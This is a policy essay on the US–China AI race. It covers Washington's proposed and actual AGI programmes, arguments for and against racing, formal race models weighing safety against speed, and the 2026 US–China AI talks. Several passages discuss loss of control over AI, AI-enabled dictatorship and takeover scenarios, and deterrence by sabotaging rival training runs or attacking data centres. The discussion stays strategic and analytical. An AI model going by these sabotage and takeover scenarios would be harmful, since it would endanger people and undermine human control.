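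The commission gave evidence that China was a serious competitor in AI, but this evidence does not show a race to AGI. USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter behind the recommendation, covers China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, state investment in chips, the national computing network and about 50 companies developing models. It also puts the United States ahead in most of the technologies that AI needs, and cites the chairman of Alibaba, who thought Chinese companies were at least two years behind. Its example of Beijing experimenting with central control over AI is a chatbot that was based on Xi Jinping's political philosophy and took its answers from a fixed pool of official sources.

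Lovely compared the claim with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The Soviet Union turned out to have four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens. Lovely also listed technical mistakes. The commission referred to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and in one sentence defined AGI both as AI at least as good as people and as AI that surpasses the best of them. These mistakes suggest that no AI specialist checked the text carefully, but they don't show that the commission was wrong about China.

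The lack of evidence is the more serious criticism, though it isn't conclusive. The commission received classified briefings and could put what it learned in a classified annex. The briefing topics it named publicly included Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese overhead surveillance, but not AI. Lovely's evidence about China's aims came largely from the 2017 plan, and one reader objected that a seven-year-old public document is weak evidence of what leaders privately want. The commission's failure to make its case does not show that China's leaders had no interest in AGI.

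### What Washington has done since

There is no public sign that Congress has created the programme, but the president has launched two other efforts whose names or descriptions suggest something similar.

In November 2025 Donald Trump signed an executive order for the Genesis Mission, and compared its urgency and ambition with those of the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy, which runs the mission, is connecting the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, and using them to train AI models for research in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and materials. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to collaborate but remained separate companies with their own chips and staff. However, the mission is meant to speed up science, and the companies still compete to build the best general models.

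The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026, is less like a national project than its name suggests. Five days earlier, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*, Trump had ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, so the name means little more than "AI task force".

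Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, which Trump asked to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead. His announcement, reproduced in RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026), does not mention building anything. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report should be due in early February 2027. Under its charter, companies are mainly responsible for managing the risks, and the force is asked to work within the government's existing powers, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. At its first meeting, in October, the force asked the president's science advisers to examine cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026).

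The five tests for a Beijing project can also show how far each American effort falls short of a single project.

| Test | Commission's proposal | Genesis Mission | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision by the top leadership | No, only advice to Congress | Yes | Yes, but only to set up a task force |
| One chain of command | Not specified | Yes, for the mission's own work | No, it coordinates agencies |
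| Pooled resources | Money and priority for orders | Government computers and data | None reported |
| Goal at the frontier of general AI | Yes | No | It wants an American lead but builds no models |
| Rival developers absorbed or subordinated | No | No | No |

Chinese officials may pay more attention to what American leaders say about these programmes than to how the programmes work. Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

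### The argument for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the fullest case for an American race to AGI in June 2024. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the reasoning behind such proposals in order to criticise it. The argument depends on four premises: China will build AGI, the first country to have it will gain lasting power, an American project would win, and winning is safer than restraint.

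#### China will build AGI

This premise can be true without any decision by the Chinese government. China's private developers are only months behind the American ones, and the founders of DeepSeek and Moonshot say openly that they want to build AGI. The state may also be more committed than its public documents suggest. *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower* quotes the physicist Steve Hsu, who met investors and technologists in Beijing in 2024. Hsu found "quiet confidence" that China would not fall far behind in the race to AGI, and reported national plans for the necessary data centres and chips.

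Those plans exist, but they are for computing that the whole economy will share. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a country is racing only if its main aim in AI development is to reach AGI before anyone else. In 2025 they thought no country was racing, because governments were investing little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries, and many of the best models were open.

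Some of these signs have since weakened because both governments have moved to restrict foreign access to their best models and Beijing has reportedly limited travel by AI staff. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still saw much less secrecy and control than in the nuclear arms race. They also noted that the United States had agreed to sell China more powerful chips, which a government determined to win a race would be unlikely to do.

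Chinese companies will quite likely build AGI some time after American ones do, but there is little evidence that Beijing is trying to build it first. If it were, an American emergency programme would be much easier to justify. Chinese developers also learn from American models, so a faster American programme would probably speed them up too.

#### The first country to have AGI gains lasting power

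Helberg argued that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. AGI might shift it more than earlier technologies did because it could take over the work of improving AI. Rendall and colleagues cite the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI development continues without an agreed slowdown. At ten times the normal pace, a six-month lead would equal about five years of ordinary progress. The leading country might learn to find its rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a reliable missile defence, and so no longer fear nuclear retaliation.

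Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that such power would depend on how far ahead a country was, which may matter more than who reached AGI first. If AI improves through many levels of capability, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The country behind could also steal the leader's model. On a common five-level scale of cybersecurity, AI companies are at about level two or three, and only level five would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. An extremely fast takeoff could open a wide gap before a rival caught up, but it would also make the leading country more likely to lose control of its own AI.

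The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945, but the monopoly did not give it control over the Soviet Union. In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern Branwen asks what supporters of a race would do after reaching AGI a year or two before China. If they did nothing, China would catch up. To stay ahead, the United States would have to disarm China or force it to stop developing AI. According to Rendall and colleagues, Aschenbrenner seems to assume that the United States could do this without unacceptable harm, and that China would not attack first.

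#### An American project would win

The evidence for this premise is better, at least for the next few years. American developers are already ahead and have far more computing power. A national project could collect enough chips for larger training runs than any company can manage. It might also protect its models better, since a government can impose security measures that a company would find too slow or expensive.

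But the United States already leads without a national project, so the figures do not show that it needs one. A merger would also cause much the same harms as in China, including the loss of researchers and weaker competition. The security benefits would come late. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think quick fixes over a few months are very unlikely to bring AI developers up to the top two security levels. In the meantime, the project would be the most valuable target for foreign spies.

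The lead might also shrink if China responded by concentrating its own chips. An American project that would easily beat today's separate Chinese companies might have a harder time if they merged.

#### Winning is safer than restraint

Aschenbrenner argued that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". If the United States were far enough ahead, it could slow down at the most dangerous point to work on alignment (making AI act as its designers intend). It could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. He also argued that if China won the race, it might use AGI to make authoritarian rule permanent.

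Supporters of racing also doubt that going slowly would make AI much safer, because researchers may need very capable models to study or use as assistants before they can solve alignment. Sarah Kreps makes a military version of this argument in an essay in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). She argues that faster development could make relations between states more stable. One reason might be that it would shorten the period before AGI, when nobody knows who is ahead.

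A lead makes AI safer only if the leading country is willing to slow down and let the lead shrink. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a government in a race has less reason to stop when tests reveal a dangerous model, so the tests are much less useful. If racing doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it.

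Alignment would also solve only part of the problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four other routes to catastrophe: a small group could misuse an obedient AGI, a rival could start a preventive war, society could break down under rapid change, and people could gradually hand over power to AI. Laws and treaties would be important protections against all four, but they take time to establish. Even if the United States won the race, whoever controlled the AI could use it to impose a dictatorship at home.

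Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise the dispute as a simple game. The numbers below are meant only to rank the outcomes by how good they are for the United States.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3 | 0 |
| United States races, according to supporters | 4 | 2 |
| United States races, after the objections | 3 | 1 |

Under the supporters' payoffs, the United States should race whatever China does. Under Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revised payoffs, the United States gains nothing by racing if China holds back, but it still gets 1 instead of 0 by racing if China races. Racing is therefore never the worse choice as long as the American decision does not affect China's. The objections defeat the case for racing only if holding back would also make China less likely to race.

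The game can show roughly how much less likely. Let *p* be the chance that China races if the United States holds back, and *q* the chance that it races if the United States does. On the revised numbers, holding back is worth 3(1 − *p*) on average, and racing is worth 3(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 3 − 2*q*. Holding back is therefore better when

*p* < ⅔*q*.

If an American project made a Chinese one 90 percent likely, the United States should hold back only if doing so would lower that chance to below 60 percent, or below about 27 percent on the supporters' numbers. Different payoffs would change these thresholds, but in both cases the decision depends on how strongly Beijing would react to an American project.

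### Would an American project cause a Chinese one?

Critics of the commission's proposal think Beijing would react strongly. Their argument holds only if China is not already racing, its leaders would see an American project as a threat, and they would respond with a project they would not otherwise have started.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit when US officials worry about falling behind. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how a group of technology leaders, investors and foundations appears to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. The group included Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who later argued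 against a Manhattan Project for AGI.

What is known about Chinese policy in 2026 supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's main point, because China's leaders have shown curiosity about AGI without committing to build it. But he could judge only from public evidence, and people can be right about a story even when they have an interest in it.

The evidence for the second step comes largely from conversations. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, spent two weeks in China and asked people what might make the country take AGI seriously. Most said they didn't know. One suggestion was that the fastest way would be a high-profile project led by the American government, especially if its stated aim was American dominance. Todd concluded that calls for a Manhattan Project could easily defeat their own purpose, and that Americans who wanted to keep their lead would do better to stay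 quiet.

This is thin evidence, because it is one suggestion from a group that mostly had no answer, and there is no sign that any of them would take part in the decision. Hsu got the impression from his contacts in Beijing that national plans were already under way. China's leaders might also dismiss an American AGI project as science fiction, at least until it produced something alarming.

The secret lithography project is better evidence that Beijing responds to American pressure with state projects. It took shape after the United States began trying to block sales of EUV machines to China, which took away something China needed. An American AGI project would not necessarily do that, but in practice it probably would, because a country that went ahead with one would, Todd thought, also need much stricter export controls.

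A weaker possible precedent is the May 2017 match in which Google's AlphaGo beat the best Chinese player at the board game Go. Two months later, the State Council published its first national AI plan. USCC notes that Chinese commentators call the match a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. But the plan grew out of a speech Xi gave in 2014, so the match can at most have made the work more urgent.

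The hardest step to establish in the argument that an American project would provoke a Chinese one is that China would not have started one anyway. American companies might alarm Beijing just by succeeding, since a model that could break into Chinese power grids would be frightening whether a company or the government had built it. Their success could then provoke a Chinese project even if Washington avoided a Manhattan Project, perhaps a year or two later.

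Critics could reply that who controls a model matters as well as what it can do. A company sells its models abroad and has reasons to avoid a war. If the American government took over the leading companies and announced that it wanted dominance, Chinese leaders who favoured restraint would struggle to defend their position. Even a delay would be valuable if the two governments used it to negotiate.

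The claim that an American Manhattan Project for AI would provoke a Chinese one is untested, because no American government has started a unified AGI project. The Genesis Mission comes closest. A year after Trump compared it with the Manhattan Project, there was no known Chinese equivalent, which suggests that the comparison alone is not enough to provoke one. This is little evidence of how the Chinese government would react if the US government merged OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

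The claim that an American project would provoke a Chinese one therefore rests on interviews and inference. It is reasonable to expect an open bid for dominance to make a Chinese project more likely. But in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revised game, American restraint has to reduce the chance of a Chinese race by more than a third, and the evidence is too weak to show whether it would.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

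China might also respond by attacking the American project instead of copying it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that an American attempt to gain exclusive control of superintelligent AI could provoke fierce retaliation from China, possibly a cyberattack (as reported in Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*).

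Hendrycks and colleagues describe a form of deterrence they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, under which neither side starts a nuclear war because both would be destroyed. A state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence has reason to fear that the rival will use the AI to dominate it, or will lose control of the AI. The threatened state could start with covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, then move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage and attack would be cheaper and more likely to work than trying to win the race. If every government knows that its rivals can stop its project in these ways, none has much to gain from a bid for dominance.

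The main reply is that cyberattacks and sabotage may fail, which would leave only missile strikes, the most dangerous option. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a large state-backed project to have much better security than today's companies, and perhaps thousands of AI agents looking for weaknesses in its software. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with another nuclear power over something that looked harmless, and the threat of missile strikes would not deter anyone if nobody believed it. But a government that believed it was about to lose permanently might carry out the threat, and the result could be a nuclear war.

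Nuclear deterrence also works partly because governments can count missiles and see tests. Outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether a data centre is training a superintelligence or serving customers, so a government could attack by mistake or miss the real project. Deterrence against AI projects would probably also be temporary, because better algorithms need fewer chips and a project might eventually not need a data centre large enough for an enemy to find.

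These objections are strongest against the claim that MAIM would provide lasting stability, and they don't show that an American project would be safe from attack. Delaying the project by even a few months would still be worthwhile for China, especially if its own developers were close behind. Sabotage might also appeal to Beijing more than starting a national project of its own, because China is short of advanced chips but has capable hackers. A Chinese project would face the same danger from the United States, as DeepCent does in *AI 2027*.

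## A formal model of the race with a Chinese state project added

A Chinese state project could make AI more dangerous by prompting the leading American developer to spend less time on safety. How much less would depend on how close behind the project was, how badly the project's leaders wanted to avoid losing, and who else was in the race. Many later studies of this problem build on a small mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013).

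### How the model works

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A disaster is equally bad for everyone, and the losers' safety levels do not affect it.

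Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e*, its enmity, is how much it minds a rival's win. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who builds the AI. A team with enmity 1 takes the extreme view that a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster. A government that feared human extinction more than American dominance would have an enmity below 1, however much it disliked the United States.

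### How much safety the leader can afford

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The pursuer can overtake only if its score is higher, so its safety level has to be below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's. It can let the leader win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it, or it can cut its own safety just enough to win, which is worth almost *s* − Δ. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

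*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

Safety cannot exceed 1, so the highest level the leader can choose without inviting the pursuer to overtake is

*s* = min(1, Δ/*e*).

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. For two teams, they draw each capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, μ, so the average lead is μ/3. When μ is smaller than *e*, the formula gives an average disaster risk of 1 − μ/(3*e*), which matches the result in their paper. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) also derive the formula, as a special case of a more general model, in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*.

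The formula depends on the pursuer's enmity, not the leader's, so a leader with no hostility towards its rival would still have to cut corners if the rival couldn't bear to lose.

With enmity 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3, so the disaster risk is 70 percent. A lead of 0.1 gives a risk of 90 percent. If the pursuer's enmity were 0.5, the same leads would give risks of 40 and 80 percent.

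The model measures a lead as a fraction of the delay that full precautions would cause. If full precautions would delay a team by a year, a six-month lead would count as 0.5, and the risk at enmity 1 would be 50 percent. If the delay were three years, the same lead would count as about 0.17, and the risk would be 83 percent. Nobody knows how long full precautions would take, so the percentages are useful for comparing cases but not as forecasts.

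### Adding a second American company

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, though they mention varying it as a possible refinement. The extension below does so, and is not in their paper. Each rival has its own distance behind the leader and its own enmity towards it. The leader has to make sure that none of them wants to overtake, so its safety level is the smallest of the limits that the rivals set:

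*s* = min(1, Δ₁/*e*₁, Δ₂/*e*₂, …).

Suppose a second American company is 0.05 behind the leader with an enmity of 0.2. Its enmity is low because, although it would lose customers if the leader won, its staff would still live in the same country under the same government. This company limits the leader's safety to 0.05/0.2 = 0.25. A Chinese project that is 0.3 behind with an enmity of 1 limits it to 0.3/1 = 0.3. The leader therefore chooses the lower limit, 0.25, as it would if the Chinese project did not exist.

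The Chinese project starts to matter when its gap falls below 0.25. It can then set the limit from third place, even though the American company is still much closer to the leader. When all teams have the same enmity, only the team in second place matters.

| Situation | Limit from US rival | Limit from Chinese project | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese project 0.3 behind | 0.25 | 0.30 | 75% |
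| Chinese project 0.2 behind | 0.25 | 0.20 | 80% |
| Chinese project 0.1 behind | 0.25 | 0.10 | 90% |
| Chinese project 0.1 behind, with enmity 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 80% |
| Chinese project 0.3 behind, US rival's enmity halved | 0.50 | 0.30 | 70% |
| Chinese project 0.3 behind, no US rival | None | 0.30 | 70% |

The last two rows show what would happen if the American companies competed less intensely with each other. The leader could be a little safer, but the Chinese project would then hold its safety level at 0.3. American companies that blame China for their haste may be reacting to each other, as in the first row, but if they competed less, the Chinese project would have more influence on their pace.

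### The number of teams and what they know

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: nobody knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, or everyone knows every team's. The percentages below come from their formulas, with enmity set to 1 and maximum capability set to 2.

| Average disaster risk | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability | 0% | 60% |
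| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 67% |
| All capabilities are public | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When nobody knows who is ahead, each of *n* teams has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A reckless team suffers from its own recklessness only if it wins, so it has less reason to be careful in a larger field. When capabilities are public, an extra team makes it more likely that somebody is close behind the leader. An exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters much more than cutting corners, because then only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

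Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowing more makes the race more dangerous on average, because a leader that can see a rival just behind it has to give up safety to stay ahead. But when enmity is lower and skill matters little, public information can be safer than private information.

### What a Chinese merger would change

#### Fewer teams

A merger would lower the average risk in the model by reducing the number of teams. But this average treats each team's capability as a random draw, and the Chinese developers are all known to be behind the American leader. If a merger removed the weaker ones and left the best one's capability unchanged, the leader's safety level would stay the same.

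The benefit of a merger would be clearer if China were ahead. A leading Chinese developer with domestic rivals close behind would have to cut corners on safety to stay in front, and merging with them would remove that pressure. The merged project's safety would then depend on its lead over the Americans and the enmity between the two sides.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, offer a better argument for merging. In their model, companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts spending towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe, so merging companies can lower that risk. When there are few competitors, giving each one more resources can also make the race safer, because each has enough to spend on both. A merged Chinese developer with extra chips from the state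 might therefore be more careful than the companies it replaced. This depends on its leaders wanting to use the extra chips for safety, which they probably would not if they had started the project to catch up with the United States.

#### A smaller or larger gap

A merger could bring the Chinese project closer to the leader by pooling chips, or set it back if researchers left.

If a successful merger cut the project's gap from six months to two, as in *AI 2027*, and full precautions took a year, the gap would fall from 0.5 to about 0.17 of the time needed for full precautions. The project would then constrain the leader more than the American rival does, and the disaster risk in the example would rise from 75 to 83 percent. If the merger went badly and the gap widened to nine months, the risk would stay at 75 percent, because the American rival would be as close as before.

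In later models, a closer race is not always more dangerous. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), states decide whether to deploy a technology before they have learned to control its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. If hostility is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it deploys the technology before it can control the risks, and the shared risk then falls if it catches up.

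Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out this kind of desperate gamble because it assumes that a losing team does no damage. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk too, as they would if both sides ran dangerous tests. The larger the loser's share of the risk, the less safety both sides choose. So a Chinese project too far behind to affect the leader in the table could still be dangerous itself.

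Some experimental evidence suggests that people take more risks when they are losing. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 participants play a race in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also paid more, but they raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end. Players who were behind chose unsafe moves more often than players who were ahead, and the most reliable predictor of an unsafe move was an unsafe move by the opponent in the previous round. These findings are tentative because the researchers looked for them only after their planned tests had found nothing. Players also risked only their own payoffs, whereas an AI disaster would hurt both sides.

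#### More enmity, probably

A company that loses the race loses customers and perhaps its independence, while a government may fear that losing would force it to obey a foreign power permanently. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity depends on the existing rivalry between states and on how much power the technology would give the winner. They think the United States would have accepted less risk in building the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany.

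If a private Chinese developer 0.1 behind the leader had an enmity of 0.5, it would limit the leader's safety to 0.2. If the state took over the developer and its enmity rose to 1, the limit would fall to 0.1 and the disaster risk would rise from 80 to 90 percent, even though the gap with the leader hadn't changed. An openly hostile American project could have the same effect by making Beijing more afraid of losing.

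Enmity might also fall. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that losing would be much less frightening if AI did not give the winner a decisive advantage. National leaders might also take a disaster more seriously than a company would, because they are responsible for the whole country.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pause, when a catastrophe is much worse than losing. If both fear a catastrophe enough, both pause. If they fear it much less, both race, especially when they are nearly level. In between, each may prefer a joint pause but worry that the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the laggard tries to overtake it. A merger that brought China level with the United States would therefore make a race more likely, unless both governments were already very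 afraid of a catastrophe.

#### Less information

A state project would probably publish less than DeepSeek and Moonshot do now. At enmity 1, Armstrong and colleagues' results suggest that this would make the race slightly safer. The safest case is the one in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Secrecy cannot produce that case, because a secret project's developers would still know their own capability.

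Emery-Xu and colleagues reach a different conclusion because they allow for luck. In their model, the team with the higher score is more likely to win, but not certain to. A race is "decisive" if a slightly higher score makes victory nearly certain. Public information is more dangerous in very decisive races with high enmity, as Armstrong and colleagues found. It is safer in less decisive races, because a team gains little by cutting corners and may stop competing if it can see that it is far behind.

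Their historical example is the supposed "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, which led the United States into a rapid build-up that better information might have prevented. American officials could overestimate a secret Chinese project in the same way. If they thought the project was 0.1 behind when it was really 0.3 behind, the leading company might accept a 90 percent risk when 75 percent would have been enough to stay ahead.

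AI research may become more decisive as developers learn what works. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this happened with the atomic bomb between about 1940 and 1942, when estimates of the uranium it needed became much more precise. So openness might be safer early in a race and secrecy near the end, when governments would find it hardest to tell which stage they had reached.

Neither formal model quite fits the Chinese case, because a secret Chinese project could still test American AI systems, while Americans would know little about the Chinese ones. Secrecy also does harm that the formal models leave out. Rendall and colleagues argue that it hinders public debate about the risks, and that racing makes it harder for the two countries to work together on safety research.

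### How well the assumptions hold

#### One winner

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first powerful AI decides the race. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, reply that competition in AI has no finish line and that knowledge leaks too quickly for a lead to last. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it worked. DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later, partly because o1 had shown that the approach was worth pursuing.

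If leads are this short, losing does less harm and enmity should be lower, which would make the race safer. But several countries would then have powerful AI, and a careless country could cause a disaster without winning the race, so the risk to everyone would no longer depend only on the leader's safety level.

The strongest argument for a single winner is that a small lead could grow quickly once AI can improve itself. Arbel and Tokson doubt this, because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. They also think rivals would soon catch up once their own AI began to improve itself. That is plausible if the rivals have enough chips, but China may not have enough.

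#### Safety always costs speed

In the model, each unit of safety slows a team down by the same amount. If that amount were halved, a team could be twice as safe with the same lead, so a lead of 0.3 at enmity 1 would allow a safety level of 0.6. Developing safety methods that slow teams down less would then be the most straightforward way to reduce the risk, and American developers would have a reason to share those methods with a Chinese project.

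Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a less encouraging model by Trager and others, in which developers respond to better safety methods by building more powerful and riskier systems, much as drivers with better brakes might drive faster. The added risk can cancel out the whole benefit of the better methods. This effect is smaller when developers are already pushing performance as far as they can, because they have little room to take more risk.

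Safety work might even help a team win. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) note in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that minor accidents could slow a hasty developer by causing a public backlash. The backlash would probably be weaker against a secret state project than against a company with customers.

#### A state acts as one player

Abraham and colleagues assume that governments set national priorities and companies follow them. A merger would make this assumption more accurate for China, though probably not completely accurate. The ministries and companies in the chip programme share a goal but have still fought over Huawei's role. In the United States, the leading developer is a private company, and nobody in Washington currently chooses its safety level.

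A single Chinese authority would have one advantage over competing companies because it could make a promise on behalf of all of them. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a developer that convincingly commits to going slowly leads its rivals to slow down too.

The same is true in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If a Chinese project 0.1 behind the leader could bind itself to a safety level of 0.6, the leader could raise its own to almost 0.7 and still win. Outsiders would have to be able to verify the promise. The promise would do little good while a second American company was close behind, because that company would still limit the leader to a safety level of 0.25.

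## The US–China talks of 2026 and bargaining with a single Chinese project

Xi Jinping and Donald Trump discussed AI at three meetings in 2026. They agreed that their governments would keep talking and would warn each other of serious incidents, but they did not limit what either country's developers may build.

### Beijing in May, Washington in September

When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi had agreed to a similar dialogue with Joe Biden in 2023, and officials met once, in Geneva in 2024.

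The White House announced two measures in connection with Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The first is a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and the second is a communication channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council published almost the same three sentences as the White House, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two versions side by side. The main difference is that the Chinese version uses "AI" wherever the American one uses "SI".

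The White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, "superintelligence", instead of "artificial intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the phrase used by the US side", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*. Trump uses the term for AI in general, so the US name for the dialogue is not evidence that the two governments discussed limits on superintelligence in the usual sense.

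The incident channel is the most practical result of the September summit, but the White House gave no date for opening it. The Greek trade publication InfoCom pointed out that the White House also did not define which incidents would justify a call or what each side would have to disclose. The channel will also work only if both sides are willing to answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

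Officials said more in the days around the summit than they put in writing. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, suggested that the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups (Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*). Trump was less interested in restraint. Before the meeting he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*). Afterwards he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and was ahead by at least a year, perhaps two (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Most experts who spoke to VandeHei that week put the lead at about six months, though he added that nobody can measure it reliably.

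### Shenzhen in November

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was the most specific public proposal about frontier models from either government. It is unclear whether the exchange has taken place.

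Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, summarised in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Beijing also announced an "action plan" for the wider relationship, without details or a timetable, and left chips out of its account. The White House had not published its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared the next day.

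On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us", because super intelligence "may be too super". He did not explain what the guardrails would cover or when officials would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the same day that the leaders had agreed never to launch a major military operation without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The agreement he described would go further than the one Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the governments have yet to decide which operations count as major and how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military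 AI*.

| | Washington published | Beijing published | Officials added in speeches and interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | A dialogue, an incident channel and a next exchange by November | The same, under the name "AI" | Possible topics (Bessent); no "brakes" (Trump) |
| November | No account by 20 November | Xi's call for communication on safety risks and for human control | "Joint guardrails" (Trump); humans in major military decisions (Bessent) |
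| Limits on frontier development | None | None | None |

Bessent said explicitly that the military understanding would not affect the competition. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, told Global Times that Washington seemed to want to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its own technological lead. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar, thought Beijing wanted delay and that Xi had achieved it by keeping the talks going (*As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*, 2026). Both scholars could be right, and neither government's aim requires an agreement on how powerful the next models are allowed to be.

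One Chinese account comes closer to describing a race. In the Hong Kong outlet HK01, Li Yan, who directs an institute at a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security, described AI as a prisoner's dilemma in which louder calls to slow down only make everyone go faster. To reduce misjudgement, Li proposed incident notices and red lines around the most dangerous behaviour.

### Would a single project be easier to bargain with?

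If the two governments wanted to limit frontier development, Xi would have to make DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot and several others comply. With a merged project, he would have to control only one organisation. If each of five developers independently had a 95 percent chance of keeping to a limit, the chance that all five would do so is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent, compared with 95 percent for a single project.

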